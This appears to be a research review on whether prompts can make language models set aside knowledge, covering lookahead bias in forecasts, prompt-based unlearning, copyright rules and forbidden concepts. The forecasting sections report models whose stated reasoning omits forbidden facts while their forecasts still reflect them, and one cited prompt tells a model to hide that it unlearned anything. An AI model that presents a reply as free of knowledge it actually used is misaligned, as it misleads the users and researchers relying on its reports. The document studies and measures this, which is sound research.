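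The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends heavily on the condition "without further assumptions". Researchers can compare accuracy before and after the end of the training data, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues do themselves, and a fall from 98% to 40% is informative. The argument is stronger when accuracy under a cutoff is middling, because skill and partial recall are then hard to tell apart.

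### Hiding the company's name

Another common precaution is masking, which replaces names, dates, places and figures with placeholders so that the model can't tell which outcome to recall. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the opening statements of company earnings calls and asked GPT-4o to identify them. It named the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, in 66% of calls by large companies and in 31% of calls by small ones. One masked statement mentioned production bottlenecks, a large order and a network of design centres. GPT-4o correctly identified the company as the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the quarter as the first of 2018.

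Masking worked better on short texts. GPT-4o identified the company from a single masked headline only 7.5% of the time, even among the largest companies. This is five times the rate of random guessing, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues note, but always naming the company with the most headlines would have been right 7.0% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model recognised the companies.

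A short headline that is too vague to identify a company may also be too vague to support a forecast. "A company reported weak demand" gives little to work with, but adding that the company makes smartphones and that demand was weak in China at the end of 2018 points to Apple.

### The same figures in 2008 and 2030

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, check for forbidden knowledge by changing only the date in the prompt and seeing whether the forecast changes. The test does not require knowing what a model without that knowledge would forecast.

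One of their prompts forbids the model to use any knowledge of the world after 15 May 2002, apart from the statistics in the prompt. It gives the current date as 15 May 2005, the Federal Reserve's interest rate as 3.0%, economic growth as 3.6% and inflation as 3.5%. The model must forecast the interest rate a year ahead and explain its reasoning. A second version keeps the same figures and cutoff but changes the current date to 15 February 2030. A model that used only the figures and its knowledge up to the cutoff should give much the same forecast in both cases.

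Eliseev and Seleznev collected 100 forecasts with each date and compared the two sets using

D = the largest value of |F_true(x) − F_2030(x)| for any x

where F(x) is the share of forecasts at or below x. To see whether D was larger than chance would produce, they shuffled the 200 forecasts between the two groups 10,000 times and recalculated it. They repeated this for 80 quarters from 2005 to 2025, for forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth, with three open models (Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1).

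All three models failed on all three indicators, even after a correction for the number of comparisons. A model fails if the difference is large enough in a single quarter, so it is hard to judge the size of the problem from the failures alone. But the differences were widespread, and most noticeable around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. Interest rates were near zero from 2010 to 2012, for example, and the models almost always forecast this under the true date but often forecast higher rates under the 2030 date.

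### What the explanations leave out

Eliseev and Seleznev also read samples of the explanations for two dates, November 2008 and May 2021. With a few exceptions, the models didn't mention anything that happened after the date of the forecast. But Kimi-K2 often mentioned events between the cutoff and that date, such as the financial stress before November 2008, although the prompt forbade this too.

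DeepSeek's explanations were harder to fault. The figures for November 2008 were growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%, which could suggest either a coming recession or rising inflation. Under the true date, DeepSeek argued that the very low interest rate pointed to recession, but under the 2030 date it treated inflation as the greater danger. Each argument is reasonable by itself, and only comparing them gives reason to suspect that something besides the figures influenced the choice.

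The absence of forbidden facts from an explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use them. The model writes the explanation under the same instruction as the forecast, and can leave out the word "crisis" more easily than it can remove the crisis's effect on its weights. It also writes the explanation first, so memorised knowledge can affect which argument it chooses, and the forecast can then follow from that argument. In the 2021 replies, Qwen3 often mentioned the pandemic recovery as information it wasn't allowed to use, yet its growth forecasts were higher under the true date.

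### Is the date itself fair information?

A forecaster could have good reasons to treat 2008 and 2030 differently. Someone whose knowledge ends in 2005 knows a good deal about the economy leading up to 2008 and almost nothing about the one leading up to 2030. A model may also have odd associations with particular years, or misread the prompt and treat "today" as the cutoff.

Eliseev and Seleznev tested how much the date alone affects forecasts. They set the cutoff at August 2025, near the models' release, and varied the forecast date up to 2035, a period that no model's training data could cover. The forecasts shifted somewhat, and Qwen3's growth forecasts even varied with the month. In most cases these shifts were much smaller than the differences between forecasts made with true and fake dates, but for figures from February 2025 they were about as large. Sensitivity to dates probably explains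 some of the failures, but not the largest ones.

A bigger limitation is that the main test doesn't show how far past the cutoff the models' knowledge went. A model whose training data covered the troubles of 2006 to 2008, but nothing later, would also lower its forecasts for November 2008. It would break the instruction without any information about the outcome. The models also failed a second version of the test, but there the cutoff is the forecast date, so knowledge of those troubles is allowed. That failure could come from either permitted or forbidden knowledge.

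One of the replies contains clearer evidence. Asked to forecast inflation as of August 2008, when oil prices had only just begun to fall, Qwen3 cited their sharp drop in late 2008 and early 2009.

Even if a model uses only permitted knowledge and never an outcome it remembers, its accuracy on past events may overstate its accuracy on future ones. It has read thousands of articles about the months before November 2008, but it will have read none about the months before a forecast it makes two years after its release.

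### Asking for the outcome alone

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measure how strongly a model claims to remember each outcome and check whether its forecasts are better when the claim is stronger. They give Llama 3.3 70B a company's name and a date, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day. The model can also answer "unknown". They read the probabilities for the first word of the answer and define

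lookahead propensity = P(up) + P(down)

Shares in the camera company Kodak soared on 29 July 2020 after news of a government loan to make drug ingredients. Given only the company's name and the date, Llama put the probability of "up" at 0.9999. From 2012 to 2023, the propensity was at least 0.95 in about 23% of cases. In 2024, after the end of Llama's training data, the propensity stayed below 0.0001 in all 7,806 cases.

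In a separate prompt, Llama rated 91,357 news headlines as good, neutral or bad for the company's share price, scored as 1, 0 and −1. Gao, Jiang and Yan then estimated how well the ratings predicted the next day's return. Leaving out terms that don't involve the rating, the result in percentage points was

predicted return = 0.141 × rating + 0.162 × rating × propensity

A headline rated good predicts a return 0.14 points higher than one rated neutral when the model reports no memory of the day, and 0.30 points higher when it reports remembering the day with certainty. An increase of one standard deviation in the propensity to remember strengthens the rating's effect by about 32% of its average. The corresponding figure is 12% for forecasts of companies' capital spending based on earnings calls.

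The propensity measures confidence, and a model can be confident and wrong. Llama's recalled directions predicted real returns, but only slightly. The main result also has another possible explanation. Days with heavy press coverage are easier to remember, and news may also move prices more on those days. The main regression adjusts for the company and the date but not for how important the news was.

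Gao, Jiang and Yan found no significant link between propensity and accuracy in 2024, and take this as evidence of memorisation. But propensity was almost zero for every case that year, so there was hardly any variation from which to detect a link. The ratings still predicted returns in 2024, and more strongly than before (0.44 points per step, compared with 0.21). Memory may have improved the earlier forecasts, but the model didn't depend on it to predict returns.

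None of these prompts told the model to ignore later events. The measure shows where memory is likely to affect a forecast, and researchers could use it to test whether a cutoff instruction weakens the link between the two.

### Agents that trade in the past

A trading agent can get information about future events in more ways than a model that answers a single question. It searches for news, keeps notes on earlier trades and places orders. In a backtest, which simulates trading on past prices, the developer can block every document dated after the simulated day. This prevents the agent from looking up later events with its tools, but the model's weights may still contain information about them.

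*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of such agents and simulations. For the 16 where the question applied, it checked whether the paper identified each model version and showed that its training data ended before the test period, or used an equivalent control. None met this standard fully, five met it in part, and 11 reported nothing relevant. One system, CryptoTrade, was tested on prices from 2023. Its paper discusses the training cutoff of GPT-3.5 but also reports results with GPT-4o, whose training data run to October 2023.

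These counts describe what the papers report and don't show that any particular profit came from memory. Xu and colleagues chose the studies for variety, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

An agent's model may fail to say what happened on a certain day and still have knowledge that affects its forecasts. As Xu and colleagues point out, a direct question tests only one way of bringing out the information. A model might be unable to give a bank's share price on any day in 2007 and still rate every headline about the bank a little lower because the bank later collapsed. Recall tests can therefore prove that a model has some information, but they can't set an upper limit on what it knows.

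Developers can also leak future information into a test through their choice of investments. An agent called FinCon could trade only in companies with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined. Nobody could have applied that rule at the start of the test, because it counts articles published during the test, and no instruction to the model would fix this leak.

### Models that stop at a date

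Training a model only on text from before a date, as with Talkie 1930, keeps later events out of its forecasts. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes ChronoGPT, a series of models trained this way with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. The examples that teach a model to follow instructions can also leak later knowledge, since people or newer models write them, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 remove any that seemed to depend on knowledge from 2000 or later. When asked to complete sentences about later presidents and major events, none of the models gave a correct answer for anything after its cutoff.

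These models are much less capable than ordinary ones. ChronoGPT trained on 70 billion tokens, compared with 2.2 trillion for Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, a model of similar size. An automatic judge preferred ChronoGPT's replies to Qwen's only 13% to 17% of the time.

He and colleagues also used headline ratings to choose shares to buy and to bet against from 2007 to 2023. They compared the results by Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its standard deviation. For each year they used a version of ChronoGPT from before that year, which scored 0.95 overall (8.17 / 8.63). Qwen scored 1.53 and Llama 3.2 3B 1.76. A model without knowledge of the future can therefore achieve at least 54% of Llama's score (0.95 / 1.76), and the rest could come from lookahead bias or from Llama's greater ability. He and colleagues consider the bias modest here, because the 2024 version of ChronoGPT didn't outperform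 the older versions on past news.

In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a clearer effect with twelve models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and took about 2,000 hours of computing on A100 chips. To prevent leaks, they limited each model's instruction examples to words from its year's source documents and a fixed list of words such as conjunctions and pronouns.

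Yan and colleagues rated about 61,000 sets of headlines twice, once with the model from the year before the news and once with the 2024 model. A rating one standard deviation higher predicted a next-day return that was 0.283 percentage points higher with the earlier models and 0.330 points higher with the 2024 model. The Sharpe ratio rose from 3.20 with the earlier models to 3.65 with the 2024 model.

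The paper also reports a larger "lookahead premium" of 0.264 points, from a regression that measures what the 2024 model's rating adds once the earlier model's rating is known. But two equally ignorant models would also add something to each other if they made different mistakes, so this figure probably overstates the bias. The direct comparison suggests an effect of about a sixth, and part of that may reflect the 2024 model's slightly better general ability.

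DatedGPT also shows a large loss of capability, scoring about 24% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question, where guessing would score 25%. When asked about Claude Code, a product released in 2025, the 2024 model invented an answer instead of saying it didn't know. A cutoff test that accepts only "I don't know" may therefore fail a model that truly lacks the knowledge.

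These model families would allow a fairly direct test of suppression. A researcher could tell the 2024 model that its knowledge ends in 2015 and compare its forecasts with those of the model trained only on data up to 2015. Neither paper reports this comparison. Models this small may also follow a cutoff instruction too poorly for the result to apply to larger ones.

### Waiting for the outcome

In a live test, researchers record a model's forecast before the outcome exists, so the model can't have memorised the outcome. The test therefore works with the strongest models and needs no cutoff instruction. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) applies this to nowcasting, which means estimating figures such as inflation before their official release.

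Testing a model's forecasts as new figures come out can take years. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time about whether a monthly figure will rise or fall. To have an 80% chance of telling this apart from coin-flipping at the usual 5% threshold, a researcher needs about 190 independent forecasts, or 16 years of monthly figures. Daily share prices would supply that many in nine months. Forecasting many series at once is faster, but the series tend to rise and fall together, so the forecasts count for less than the same number of independent ones. Eliseev and Seleznev note that models in the top ten of one popular ranking are rarely more than two months old. A long test will therefore usually finish after people have stopped using the model.

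Testing an existing model on events after its training data end shortens the wait for outcomes, but the sample is often small. Lopez-Lira and colleagues had 17 months of inflation figures for their test of GPT-4o. They warn against using such a sample as a quick check on a longer historical test, because a substantial difference could easily go undetected. Companies' stated cutoff dates can also be unreliable, so Eliseev and Seleznev recommend starting the test period at the model's release.

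A model may forecast worse after its training cutoff because it can no longer rely on memory, or because the market has become harder to predict. Results from live tests also depend on the period tested, since they cover only the conditions that happen to occur. Live tests can't show how a current model would have handled the 2008 crisis, and the models with no knowledge of how that crisis ended are far weaker.

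## When a prompt forbids a subject, what remains inside the model?

A prompted cutoff rules out everything after a date, but a system prompt can also forbid a single subject, such as a book, a person or a news article. A ban on one subject should be easier to obey than a cutoff, because the rule names the subject, and easier to check, because the developer can search the replies for it. Some researchers have tested such prompts as a form of unlearning that takes little compute.

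### Telling a model to forget Harry Potter

*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) compared prompts with fine-tuning on three unlearning benchmarks. The first has 300 questions about the Harry Potter books, and GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 5 for familiarity with the books. The researchers' prompt told the model to answer as if it had never known about the series, and not to tell anyone that it had unlearned anything.

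The prompt halved the familiarity score of Llama 2 7B, though 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it further. With the same prompt, Llama 2 13B scored lower than the 7B model did after those 20 steps, and GPT-4 scored lower than every Llama 2 model, fine-tuned or not. Larger models probably follow the instruction better, but the comparison is uneven because only the smallest model had a fine-tuned version. The prompt also lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy on HellaSwag, an unrelated test of common sense, from 58% to 19%, while 120 steps of fine-tuning lowered it only to 56%.

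Prompting did worse on the other two benchmarks. TOFU uses a model fine-tuned on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, some of whom it must then forget. An unlearning prompt didn't change the model's responses. WMDP has multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. A prompt to answer such questions incorrectly lowered accuracy in biology from 63.7% to 48.7%, while a fine-tuning method called RMU lowered it to 31.2%.

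Thaker and colleagues conclude that guardrails can rival fine-tuning, but they count filters as well as prompts as guardrails. On TOFU, a program that searched replies for the names of two authors the model was meant to forget blocked the reply to every question about them and let through every correct answer about other authors. A prompt alone rivalled fine-tuning only in larger models on the Harry Potter task.

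In 2023, Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju proposed another kind of prompt, which contains labelled examples instead of an order to forget. It applies to classification, where the model only has to pick a label, so it offers little evidence about facts that can come up anywhere in a conversation.

### Refusing the right questions

GPT-4 got a low familiarity score, which counts as success on the benchmark, by refusing to answer questions about Harry Potter. But as with a cutoff date, the model needs the forbidden knowledge to recognise which questions to refuse. A model that had never learned about the books couldn't identify a question about Hermione Granger as off limits.

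The WMDP prompt has a similar problem. A model that knew all the answers and obeyed perfectly would score 0%. That score would reveal its knowledge, because a model that didn't know the answers would score about 25% under the same instruction by guessing among four options.

TOFU allows a better comparison. The authors it describes are fictional, so researchers can train a second model without data on the ones to be forgotten and check whether the two models behave alike, which is close to the definition of suppression. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that their filters would fail this check. They argue that this rarely matters, since a user who can only send questions to a model has no second model to compare it with. Their argument is reasonable if the goal is to keep someone's details private, but it doesn't help a researcher who needs forecasts free of memorised outcomes.

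Most unlearning benchmarks measure only a model's outputs, so they can't show whether a method has removed a fact or just hidden it. Outputs can also understate what a model stores. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes questions for which a model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, although it scored the correct answers above the wrong ones.

Long lists of forbidden subjects are also hard to enforce. When Thaker and colleagues used Llama 2 7B to filter out answers about two authors, 75% of the permitted answers got through. With ten authors on the list, only 10% did. *ICCU* (2026), a more recent method that uses refusal rules in the prompt, addresses lists that grow as new requests to forget arrive, all of which the system must honour.

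### Rules against copying

Developers also use system prompts to keep models from reproducing copyrighted text. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on news articles until it had memorised some of them, then measured how closely its output matched the originals. They tried six system prompts, three of them from commercial products. The most effective was a line from Microsoft's Bing Chat that forbade replies violating the copyright of books, news articles or song lyrics.

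This prompt had a win rate of 54.1%, compared with 19.6% for no protection. A win rate is the chance that a method produces less similar text than another randomly chosen method, so it ranks methods and doesn't measure how often a model copies. The prompt worked mainly by making the model refuse. When the model didn't refuse, it could still copy. In one case, with the article in its context window, it reproduced 154 words, and its output was identical with and without the rule.

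The rule also lowered the model's score from 40.5 to 33.4 on questions about facts in the articles. Wei and colleagues count this as harm, because copyright doesn't protect facts.

*SCOPE* (Zhang, Hu and Wan, 2025) ran the same benchmark on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. On news articles, a system prompt raised the win rate from 13% to 25% for Gemma and from 16% to 25% for Llama, the smallest improvement of the five methods tested. The paper's own method, which finds internal features that are active mainly on copyrighted text and sets them to zero, reached 72% and 70%. A win rate depends on the competing methods, so the fall from 54% to 25% doesn't show that prompts have become less effective.

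### How much text still gets through?

*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) measured copying in ordinary use. The researchers gave models harmless writing tasks, such as a travel blog post or a tutorial, and calculated the share of each reply made up of strings of at least 50 characters that also appear word for word in a large collection of web pages. Without a system prompt, this share averaged 7% to 15%, depending on the model.

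On a subset of the tasks, a system prompt that discouraged copying cut the share of copied text from about 16% to 6% for the Llama 3.1 models, and by at least 3 percentage points for the GPT and Claude models. But the models still occasionally reproduced passages of 600 to 700 characters, which matter more to a publisher than the average share.

Some of the overlap is ordinary phrasing. When the models wrote news articles, the overlap was almost twice as high for events in their training data as for later events, which suggests that about half of the overlap for the earlier events would occur without any memory of them. Part of the reduction may also be unrelated to the rule, since Anthropic's general assistant prompt, which doesn't ask for originality, lowered the average overlap slightly too.

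In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) tested whether training could make such a rule more effective. They took passages that a model had memorised and had another model paraphrase them. They then used preference training with two system prompts, "Copying: Yes" and "Copying: No". The original passage was the preferred reply under the first prompt, and the paraphrase under the second. The table shows how often, in percent, Tulu 3 8B, an open model, reproduced more than about half of a passage. The last column covers famous books and poems that the user asked for by title.

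| Model and system prompt | Web text | Famous passages on request |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no rule | 19.9 | 28.0 |
| Original model, rule against copying | 16.0 | 17.3 |
| Trained model, "Copying: No" | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| Trained model, "Copying: Yes" | 16.1 | 27.5 |

Without the training, the rule reduced copying of web text by a fifth and recitation of famous passages by more than a third. The model probably classifies a request to recite a poem as copying, but may not detect copying when it continues an obscure web page.

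The last two rows come from the same weights. The trained model can still recite famous passages about as often as the original, and a one-word change in the system prompt largely determines whether it does. When it obeys "Copying: No", it has learned to prefer paraphrasing a memorised passage, and a paraphrase still depends on the passage. A stronger version of the training reduced copying of web text to 0.1%, but also lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test from 78% to 53%.

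These rates don't carry over to other models or texts. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that memorisation varies between models, versions of a model and individual works. The same prompt may produce an exact copy once and something else hundreds of times. Wei and colleagues always took the most probable next token, which gives one reply per prompt and misses copies that appear only occasionally.

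### "Do not mention white bear"

In a 1987 experiment, people told not to think of a white bear found it hard not to. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in language models. They chose 17 concepts, including white bears, knives and passwords, and wrote prompts in which each might come up. In one, they asked the model to describe an arctic environment. They then added a ban on the concept ("Do not mention white bear"), an instruction to include it, a ban on something unrelated such as flowers, or nothing.

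For each concept, probes were trained to detect from Llama 3.1 8B's activations whether a text involved that concept. The table gives the average probe score, from 0 to 1, at the tokens associated with the concept.

| Layer | Concept not raised | Model told not to mention it | Model told to include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
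| 32 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The forbidden concept was far easier to detect than one the prompt never mentioned, and almost as easy to detect as one the model had to include. Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that a ban can keep a concept out of the text without removing it from the model's internal representations.

The first row suggests a simpler reading, in which most of the gap between a forbidden concept and an absent one shows only that the prompt contains the words "white bear". The paper counts 33 layers in a model that has 32, so layer 0 is presumably the list of numbers that the model looks up for each token before it does any processing. At that point, the numbers for "white bear" are the same whether "include" or "do not mention" comes before the words, and the two scores are identical. Most of the gap is already present at this layer.

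Ramnauth and Scassellati anticipated part of this objection. In another version, the prompt described the forbidden concept without naming it, as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". The average probe score was 0.55 in Llama, against 0.14 when the concept was absent, and the results were similar in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. But words such as "white" and "arctic" probably also appear in the texts used to train the probe to recognise white bears. In Mistral, the gap was largest at layer 0.

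### Did the ban change the text?

The researchers tested written replies only in Llama. The model named the concept in 48% of replies when told to include it, 10% when the prompt didn't raise it, and none when the prompt banned it. The last figure may overstate the ban's effect, because the researchers excluded replies that broke the ban. They had 408 replies in the other conditions but only 375 under the direct ban. If all 33 missing replies named the concept, the true rate was 8%, close to the 10% when the prompt didn't raise it.

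They also measured how similar each reply was in meaning to the concept. Replies written under the ban were closer to the concept than replies to prompts that never mentioned it, but only by 0.012, or about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.23). Telling the model to include the concept increased similarity by 0.120, ten times as much.

A ban on something unrelated, such as flowers, raised the text's similarity to a concept, such as white bears, more than a ban on the concept itself did. The average scores were 0.299 and 0.284. This could mean that any ban changes the way the model writes. But the comparison is unfair because replies that named the concept were excluded under the direct ban and kept under the unrelated ban, where they made up 12% of replies. The exclusions also lowered the direct ban's score relative to the score with no ban, so the real increase under the direct ban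 could be larger than 0.012. Removing replies that name the concept from every condition would make the comparison clearer.

### Does a ban make a word more likely?

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, make a stronger claim, that a ban can make the forbidden word more likely. They tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to gpt-oss-20b, on 5,000 short prompts. Each gives a topic, forbids a word and then adds up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text. For example, a prompt asks for text about farm animals, forbids "sheep" and continues with sentences about cows and pigs. The models didn't write replies. Instead, the researchers calculated the probability that the next word would be the forbidden one, and defined

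rebound = log₂ p(X | this much distracting text) − average log₂ p(X | the most distracting text)

Here X is the forbidden word, and each additional point means its probability doubles. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the rebound peaked at about 13 points when the distracting text was related to the topic. The forbidden word was then several thousand times as likely as after the longest distractions.

The formula compares a recent ban with a distant one, and both prompts contain the forbidden word. Language models often repeat words they have just read, so "sheep" might be just as likely after "Write about sheep". To show that the ban causes the rebound, the researchers would need to compare it with a prompt that mentions sheep equally recently but doesn't forbid them. They created prompts without the ban but didn't use them to calculate the rebound figures.

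The abstract also reports that rebound grows with longer distractions, but the detailed results mostly show it fading early. In Llama, rebound had halved by the 15th percentile of distraction length, which was probably only a few tokens because the lengths increased in powers of two. Since the forbidden word became less likely with distance, rebound can't explain why Mistral used more bullet points late in a session.

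The two studies measure different things, so their results on whether a ban strengthens a concept only seem to conflict. Neither shows that forbidding a concept makes it stronger than simply mentioning it does. Ramnauth and Scassellati measure activations and find that a ban usually leaves the concept slightly weaker than an instruction to include it does. They say they did not find the strong human effect, in which trying to avoid a thought makes it more prominent than ordinary mention would. Mann and colleagues measure the probability of a word and never compare a ban with an ordinary mention.

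### Present, but in use?

A probe shows that information is in the activations, not that the model uses it. In a study of conflicting instructions, Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that a signal can predict a model's behaviour without controlling it. Ramnauth and Scassellati acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

A model also needs some trace of the forbidden concept to obey the prompt, because it can't follow a rule about white bears without processing the words "white bear". A model that had never read about white bears would process those words too, so a high probe score doesn't help show whether a model knows about the subject.

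Mann and colleagues have stronger causal evidence. They switched off each of Llama 3 8B's more than 1,000 attention heads and measured how the forbidden word's probability changed. Most heads made little difference, while 15 to 20 accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. Some heads raised the word's probability and others lowered it. The experiment shows how a model handles a word that appears in its prompt, but not what happens to a memorised fact.

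### A forbidden fact

*Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a causal test on memorised facts. A system prompt told Llama 2 to answer truthfully in one word but never to say a certain word. The user then gave the model a sentence to complete, such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". In one version the forbidden word was the right answer, "California", and in another it was a wrong answer or an irrelevant word.

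Forbidding the right answer cut its odds more than 1,000-fold on average, counting only facts for which the ban cut the odds at least 100-fold. The average therefore measures how strong successful bans are, not how often bans succeed. A cut of that size would reduce a 96% chance of the model saying "California" to about 2%.

To find the parts of the model responsible, Wang and colleagues divided the final activations of Llama 2 7B into contributions from 1,057 components, most of them attention heads. They ran the model with and without the right answer forbidden, then copied one component's contribution from the first run into the second:

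effect of component i = L(component i from the forbidden run, the rest from the other run) − L(everything from the other run)

where L is the log-odds of the right answer. A large negative value means that the component helps to enforce the ban. Copying the 35 most important components together lowered the right answer's odds as much as the ban itself. The 13B and 70B versions needed 36 and 34.

Many of the most important heads attended strongly to the forbidden word, and more so when it was the right answer than when it was a wrong one. The prompt doesn't indicate which word is right, so at least some of these heads must be using information from the model's memory. The ban therefore seems to work partly by using the memorised fact that it forbids the model to state.

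This still doesn't settle whether the fact influences the final output. With the right answer forbidden, the model usually gave the next candidate on its list. If the right answer was "Football", for example, it might say "Tennis". A model that had never learned which sport the person played might also say "Tennis", because it too would have to name a sport other than football. Wang and colleagues had no such model for comparison. Their rule also prohibited only saying the word, so the model could still use the fact in any other way.

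### Switching the memory off

A more direct test would forbid the use of a fact and then ask a question that depends on it without naming it. For instance, the Holden Caprice is a car made by General Motors. A system prompt could tell the model to disregard everything it knows about who makes the car, and the user could ask in which city the manufacturer has its headquarters. The researchers would then run the model twice under the same rule, once normally and once with its recall of the manufacturer switched off, and calculate

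p(Detroit | rule, recall on) − p(Detroit | rule, recall off)

If the fact is suppressed, switching off its recall should make no difference to this answer or any other. The researchers would also need to run the test without the rule, to confirm that switching off recall normally changes the answer. They would then need to switch off an unrelated fact, to check that the procedure isn't just damaging the model.

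Existing methods could be combined to test whether a model still reasons with a fact it has been forbidden to use. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) asks two-step questions that depend on a fact indirectly, including one about the Holden Caprice, and strengthens or weakens the model's recall of individual facts. It found that successful recall was crucial to the model's reasoning, but it didn't forbid the model to use the fact. *Forbidden Facts* includes such a rule but no questions that depend on the forbidden fact indirectly.

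There is some reason to expect a nonzero difference. In the knowledge-neuron experiments, text that contradicted a memorised fact could strengthen the model's retrieval of that fact. A rule against using a fact also brings the fact up, so it might have the same effect even without contradicting the fact.
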